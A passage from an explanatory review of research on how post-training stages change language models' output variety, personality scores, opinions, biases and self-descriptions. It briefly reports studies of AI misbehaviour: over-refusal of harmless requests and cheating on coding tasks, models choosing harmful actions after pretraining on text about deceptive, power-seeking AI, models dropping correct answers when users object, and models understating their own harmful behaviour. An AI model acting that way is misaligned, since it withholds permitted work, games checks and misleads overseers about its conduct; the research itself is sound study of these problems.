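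The researchers trained Mistral 7B Instruct on the HH-RLHF comparisons, once with standard DPO and several times with Soft Preference Learning at different values of w. They sampled 16 replies to each of 500 prompts and scored them on three measures of variety and three of quality. The usual way to get more variety from a trained model is to raise its temperature. Soft Preference Learning balanced variety and quality better than raising the DPO model's temperature did, for all nine pairings of a variety measure with a quality measure. When they also allowed other sampling methods for the DPO model, Soft Preference Learning was best in six of the nine.

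Another of their experiments is closer to a survey. The models wrote 32 replies to each of 60 political statements, and GPT-4o-mini rated each reply on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. With w at twice β, the replies to a typical statement were more spread out than with standard DPO. Raising the DPO model's temperature to 1.4 increased the spread similarly but filled some replies with gibberish. The experiment didn't compare the spread with that of people's answers.

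These results show that changing the training objective can restore variety without changing the raters or their choices. But they don't show that the KL penalty caused the loss of variety, because a larger reward for variety would spread the answers out no matter what had narrowed them.

A version of this experiment could help distinguish sharpening from a directional reward. In the five-option example, Soft Preference Learning can undo the sharpening completely, returning both the spread and the average to the base model's values. Under the directional reward, setting w to twice β also restores almost all the variety (a standard deviation of 1.06), but the average is still 3.9 instead of 3.4. Researchers could therefore restore a tuned model's variety and check whether its answers are still more flattering than the base model's. They would need to start from a base model, whereas the chat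 experiment by Slocum and colleagues started from an already tuned one.

### Which stage loses the variety?

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports ten answers to each of 200 questions, grouped by similar wording. The base version of Qwen3-14B averaged 9.3 groups per question and the tuned version 3.6. This large drop combines the effects of all the tuning stages.

Some developers release a copy of the model after each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used these copies to follow two versions of Olmo 3 across 15 tasks. Think writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct answers directly. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with poems by Tulu 3 70B. Both studies measured how much a model's replies to the same prompt differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained:

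| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | 46% | 24% | Not compared here |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

In all three, supervised fine-tuning removed more variety than DPO did. In the older OLMo 2 models, the changes are spread more evenly across training stages. Jang and colleagues found that the error on their random-answer tasks rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) also reports a significant drop in variety at each stage of OLMo 2 7B, on two sets of prompts.

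Collapse doesn't require preference tuning. Mistral 7B v0.3's error rose from 0.20 to 0.45 after tuning, which was only supervised fine-tuning according to public descriptions. Extra training alone isn't enough to cause collapse. Qwen2.5-Coder is the Qwen2.5 base model with a large amount of further text prediction, and its error was slightly lower than the original's (0.17 compared with 0.20).

The training data seems to matter more. Karouzos and colleagues point out that only two other models generated the fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3 Think, while those for Instruct came from more varied sources. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct was fine-tuned from the already fine-tuned Think model. But this means that a second round of supervised fine-tuning restored some of the variety that the first had removed.

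*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this view. It found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset, but can also bring variety closer to the target from either side. Centaur, the model trained on human choices in experiments, also supports it. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's choices better than its base model did, even on new tasks (effect size 0.28).

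*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) likewise concludes that the effect of each stage depends on the training recipe and the model's size. It suggests that tuning mainly steers a model toward opening words such as "Sure", and that the base model's continuations after those words were already fairly uniform. This explanation fits questionnaires less well, because the whole answer may be one number.

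Reinforcement learning doesn't always remove much variety. Karouzos and colleagues also tested six Olmo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. They kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. Most of their rewards came from tasks with checkable answers, where any correct answer can earn the full reward, so the rewards did little to favor one correct answer over another. The models also solved only about as many grade-school math problems as the base model, so the training may not have changed them much.

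Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. On a coding test, Karouzos and colleagues found that over 90% of the drop in variety came from the removal of wrong answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop remained when they looked only at correct answers. Opinion questions in surveys have no wrong answers, so their removal can't explain the repetition there.

Replies can also become more alike in wording and theme without settling on a single opinion. On the conversation prompts from PRISM, many of which concern contested topics, Olmo 3 Think's replies were 78% less varied than the base model's. Yet its replies to the same prompt contradicted each other more often than they agreed, according to an automatic test for contradictions.

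## Does the change come from preference tuning at all?

Much of the change probably comes from supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference tuning. Most studies that tested models after each stage found that supervised fine-tuning changed personality scores and opinions more than preference tuning did, but none of the studies measured a response bias directly. Some of the apparent self-flattery may not be a bias, since a tuned model that reports no anxiety could be correctly describing the assistant its developers trained it to be. The best available test suggests that models' descriptions of themselves mostly reflect a general picture of AI assistants, with an added bias in their own favor.

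Comparing a base model with its tuned version can't show whether preference tuning causes the change, because most tuned versions have gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The flattering shifts that Han and colleagues and Song and colleagues found could come from either stage. The comparison among a Llama base model, its chatbot version and Centaur has the same limitation. Developers also tune on different data, so two tuned versions of the same base model can end up with different profiles.

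### Personality scores after each stage

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, ran an early test comparing models at different stages of training. Their benchmark, TRAIT, has 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Each question has two answers typical of someone high on a trait and two typical of someone low on it. A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it favors a "high" answer, so random guessing would score about 50%.

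They followed Llama 2 7B through the two stages that produced a model called Tulu 2. Supervised fine-tuning raised agreeableness by 22.9 points and lowered extraversion by 22.9. DPO then added only 0.6 to agreeableness and 1.6 to extraversion. Those figures come from a single prompt, but the averages over three prompts in the paper's appendix are similar. The appendix also covers other models:

| Model | Agreeableness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
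|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 53.2 | 55.1 | 33.9 |
| Tulu 2, after supervised fine-tuning | 76.0 | 35.3 | 20.2 |
| Tulu 2, after DPO | 75.4 | 35.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, Meta's own chat version | 76.2 | 47.2 | 38.9 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 73.8 | 41.3 | 18.2 |
| Mistral 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 73.7 | 35.3 | 23.1 |
| Zephyr (Mistral 7B), after DPO | 67.2 | 35.2 | 40.0 |

The Tulu 2 result looks like strong evidence for the supervised stage, but the Llama 2 base model's agreeableness score was close to what guessing would produce. The Mistral base model already scored 74, and supervised fine-tuning left it there. Some of Llama 2's rise may therefore reflect learning to answer the questions sensibly rather than becoming more agreeable. (It wasn't simply guessing on everything, since it scored 76 on conscientiousness.)

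Zephyr is an exception to the claim that DPO hardly matters. DPO raised its neuroticism score by 17 points, with increases under all three prompts, and lowered its agreeableness score by more than six points. Both changes make the model look worse, so preference tuning can have a large effect without making a model look better.

Lee and colleagues attribute the small effect of DPO on Tulu 2 to its training data. They trained a classifier to label text as typical of people high or low on a trait, then applied it to the training examples. For seven of the eight traits in TRAIT, the balance of high and low examples in the supervised data matched the direction in which the model moved. In UltraFeedback, the preference data, the preferred and rejected replies had almost the same balance, so they gave DPO little information about personality. This is plausible for Tulu 2, but it can't be the full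 explanation, because Zephyr's developers also used UltraFeedback, according to public descriptions.

The fall in extraversion doesn't fit a general shift toward desirable traits, because people usually prefer to score high on extraversion. Llama 2's openness score also fell, from 69 to 63, after the supervised stage. Lee and colleagues compare the profile of tuned models with the traits people want in a good teaching assistant, which reflect the needs of a job more than the way people like to see themselves.

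But TRAIT's questions are about what to do in a situation, not what the model is like. In one question, someone who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful. Recommending solo walks counts as low extraversion, although it may simply be good advice. The benchmark's results may therefore show how tuning changes the model's advice rather than its self-description.

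### Opinions and safety behavior

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models' opinions in the same way in *Value Drifts*. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models in stages and gave them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The choice of supervised data clearly affected the model's replies about immigration. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the share of neutral replies by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of that change happened in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised the neutral share by only one point and the supportive share by 15. These shifts resembled the stances in the training data, where 72% of the sampled WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

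The researchers' figures are less clear than their conclusion that ordinary preference tuning changes little afterwards. On UltraFeedback, DPO moved no share by more than 13 points across three topics. But PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm used in RLHF, raised the supportive share on climate change by 20 points, and SimPO, a variant of DPO, raised it by 27. Both increases are larger than Alpaca's 15-point effect on immigration.

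Bhatia and colleagues also built preference data in which the two replies took opposite sides. When they marked the supportive reply as better, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support on immigration by 53 points. Preference tuning can therefore change a model's opinions a great deal if the replies being compared express different opinions, but in standard datasets they mostly differ in style. The same may apply to flattering self-descriptions, which raters of ordinary chat replies rarely have to compare.

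The algorithm mattered too. PPO barely changed the model's stance on immigration, even with the contrasting pairs. The stance moved further with a smaller β, as the theory predicts, but the paper reports that under DPO it moved further with a larger β. This mismatch is another reason to be careful about applying the earlier formulas to real training runs.

Even where supervised fine-tuning causes the change, human raters may be the original source. WildChat's replies came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had tuned on human preferences. A model trained to imitate those replies could pick up the preferences of GPT-3.5's raters without any preference tuning of its own. Comparing a model before and after each training stage shows when it acquired a habit, but tracing the habit's origin also requires knowing who or what wrote the training examples.

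The supervised stage also matters in larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions of their base models that had been given only supervised fine-tuning. The two sets of models behaved much alike on tests that included refusing harmless requests, cheating on coding tasks and making bad choices in dilemmas. This is an informal post about safety behavior, and it doesn't extend the finding to other companies' models.

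A follow-up from Google DeepMind, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that the Gemini models trained only with supervised fine-tuning express negative emotion that other models don't, so this training evidently doesn't always produce a calm and cheerful assistant. It also reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the supervised data often fails to remove the trait, so a habit may not come from the examples that most obviously display it.

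A brief search found no study that measured response bias at each published stage of OLMo 3 or Tulu 3. Researchers have used these models to track the loss of variety, much of which happened during supervised fine-tuning, and *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) uses the OLMo 3 stages to study emotion concepts. Giving the model at every stage the same questionnaire, with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, would fill the gap with fairly little effort.

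### Did the base model already have the bias?

In *Instructed to Bias* (2024), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues looked for the source in a different way, by testing three families of models for decision biases well known in people. One was the certainty effect, a preference for sure things. People often take a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, even though the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. Another was belief bias, in which people judge whether an argument is logically valid partly by whether its conclusion is believable.

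A bias score of 0 means that the biasing feature made no difference to the model's choices, and 1 is the maximum in the human direction. The GPT-3 family is the most informative because it includes a version tuned on instructions and a later one that also had RLHF:

| Bias | Base model | Instruction-tuned | With RLHF as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
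| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Most of the belief bias appeared with instruction tuning, while the certainty effect grew more at the RLHF step. OpenAI hasn't published the full differences between these versions, so something other than RLHF may have caused the later rise. Mistral 7B Instruct, which the paper describes as having only instruction tuning, also showed all three biases more strongly than its base model. This also matters for the personality results, because Han and colleagues included a Mistral 7B Instruct model among the six tuned models they compared with base models.

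A score near 0 doesn't prove that a base model lacks the bias, since a model that can't follow the task will also score about 0. When the researchers added a few examples of the question format to the prompt, base Mistral's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's 0.29 without examples. The tuned version's score also rose with examples. Tuning may therefore have exposed a bias Mistral already had, but the other base models stayed close to 0 even with examples.

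Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this idea by tuning OLMo 7B and T5 11B on both their own and each other's instruction data. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases. Patterns of bias should be similar among models that share tuning data if the biases come from that data, or among models that share a base if they come from pretraining.

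Models that shared a base model were more alike than models that shared tuning data. On a measure where 1 means tight, separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by tuning data scored 0.03. Base model also mattered more than tuning data for versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets. Instruction tuning doesn't strengthen the certainty effect or one form of belief bias in every model. After tuning, OLMo-based models mostly leaned away from the human bias and T5-based models mostly leaned toward it, whichever data they had received.

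A score of 0.10 still means the groups overlap a lot, and OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as pretraining text. Also, if tuning raised every bias score by 0.3 in every model, models with the same base would still resemble each other most, even though tuning had exaggerated all their biases. Itzhak and colleagues therefore show where many of the differences between models come from, but not how far tuning shifts all the models together. Their controlled experiment also left out preference tuning. Its 32 biases included social desirability bias, but grouping models by their overall pattern doesn't show how tuning changed that one.

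### What text about AI does to personality scores

Pretraining could also teach a model what AI assistants are like before any tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most AI-related material filtered out. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, to the ordinary text. These documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

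When told that they were AI systems, the base models chose the harmful action at very different rates. In test scenarios closely related to the synthetic documents, the rate was 45% for the ordinary model, 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI, 51% for the model trained on text about badly behaved AI, and 31% for the model trained with most AI text removed.

The researchers also gave the base models TRAIT, again telling them that they were AI systems. The model that had read about well-behaved AI scored lower than the ordinary model on psychopathy and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. The Big Five scores hardly differed between models. Text about AI can therefore change some personality scores without any tuning, but this experiment offers little evidence that such text makes tuned models describe themselves as calm and agreeable. The synthetic documents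 were about topics like deception and seeking power, so text about friendly, patient chatbots might have changed the Big Five scores more.

The influence of pretraining persisted after all the models received the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. The model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI fell to 21%, also below the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to suppress in later training.

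### Flattery or a job description?

A chatbot that denies ever worrying may be describing its role, even though a person who said the same would probably be exaggerating. Similarly, the Marlowe-Crowne scale treats the claim that you never hesitate to help someone in trouble as a sign of social desirability bias, but the claim may be close to accurate for an assistant trained to help anyone who asks. In that case, the assistant scores higher because the scale was designed for people.

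This assistant-role explanation accounts for the fall in extraversion on TRAIT better than flattery does, since an assistant has no particular reason to recommend company. It is harder to reconcile with Salecha and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's answers became more flattering as it saw more items at once, because its role was the same with one item as with 20. A defender could reply that a long questionnaire makes the model answer as a human test-taker instead of as an assistant, but then its answers no longer describe its role.

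Another result fits neither explanation well. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compared answers to 40 psychological scales from 15 people and the models they regularly used. The models reported less anxiety and depression and scored higher on social-desirability scales, as both explanations predict. But they also scored higher on several scales of aggression and hostility, traits that neither a flattering respondent nor a good assistant would claim.

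The models may have been partly imitating their users, since each person's scores correlated with their model's at between 0.44 and 0.88. But this is weak evidence, because some scales usually produce higher scores than others, and two unrelated profiles can correlate for that reason alone.

### Asking the model to be someone else

If a model's flattering answers only describe its assistant role, they should stop being flattering when it answers as a typical person. The closest test comes from Chapala and colleagues, who had models answer political questions as imaginary survey respondents. The models still leaned toward approved answers. On questions about refugees, health insurance, drug addiction and gay marriage, Llama 3.1 8B's answers concentrated on the desirable option, while real people's answers were more spread out. The assistant role can't easily explain this unless the model stayed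 in it. But the questions were about politics rather than personality, and the approved answers were also the left-leaning ones.

Okada and colleagues had models play invented people with known traits, and this design could provide a better test. If a model still made an anxious character sound calm when told to answer honestly, the assistant role would be a poor explanation for the distortion. Running the test on a base model and again after each stage of tuning would show when the distortion appeared.

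### Comparing answers with behavior

Another approach is to check whether a model's self-description is true. Song and colleagues ranked the values and traits of eight tuned models in two ways, by questionnaire and by how likely the models were to give replies that expressed each one. Rankings from two questionnaires on the same subject agreed fairly well, with average rank correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality. The questionnaire rankings agreed much less with the reply rankings, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.31 for values and 0.11 to 0.26 for personality. People's questionnaire answers did help predict which of the replies they identified with, so the replies have some connection to the questionnaires.

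When Han and colleagues prompted models to take on an agreeable personality, the models' reported agreeableness rose sharply, but they were no more likely to change their answer to a moral dilemma to match a user's opinion. Questionnaire answers that predict a model's behavior poorly could still accurately describe the role its developers had in mind.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, came closest to separating these possibilities. Across nine sets of tests, they measured how often models did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and, separately, those of "capable AI agents in general". A model with real self-knowledge should do better when asked about itself.

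Given only a description of each situation, models predicted their own behavior poorly, with an average correlation of just 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but their predictions about AI agents in general matched their behavior about as well (0.28), and other models' predictions about themselves matched it better (0.35). Models' self-predictions therefore seem to draw mostly on a general idea of how AI assistants behave, much as the assistant-role explanation implies.

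But models also gave rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Their self-reports understated their real rates by 19 points on average, and by 42 on one benchmark of misuse under pressure. Asking about AI agents in general removed most of the understatement. A model that was simply describing AI assistants should have given similar answers to both questions, so the difference is good evidence that models describe themselves too favorably, in addition to playing the assistant role.

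The models may lean that way just because they have learned to speak well of themselves in the first person. Blandfort and Pawar also used a list experiment, in which a respondent reports only how many statements in a list apply, not which ones. Survey researchers use this method to get more honest answers about embarrassing behavior. It didn't recover accurate answers from the models where direct questions had failed, which suggests that they weren't concealing knowledge of their own behavior. The study doesn't compare tuned models with their base models, so it can't show which stage of training is responsible.
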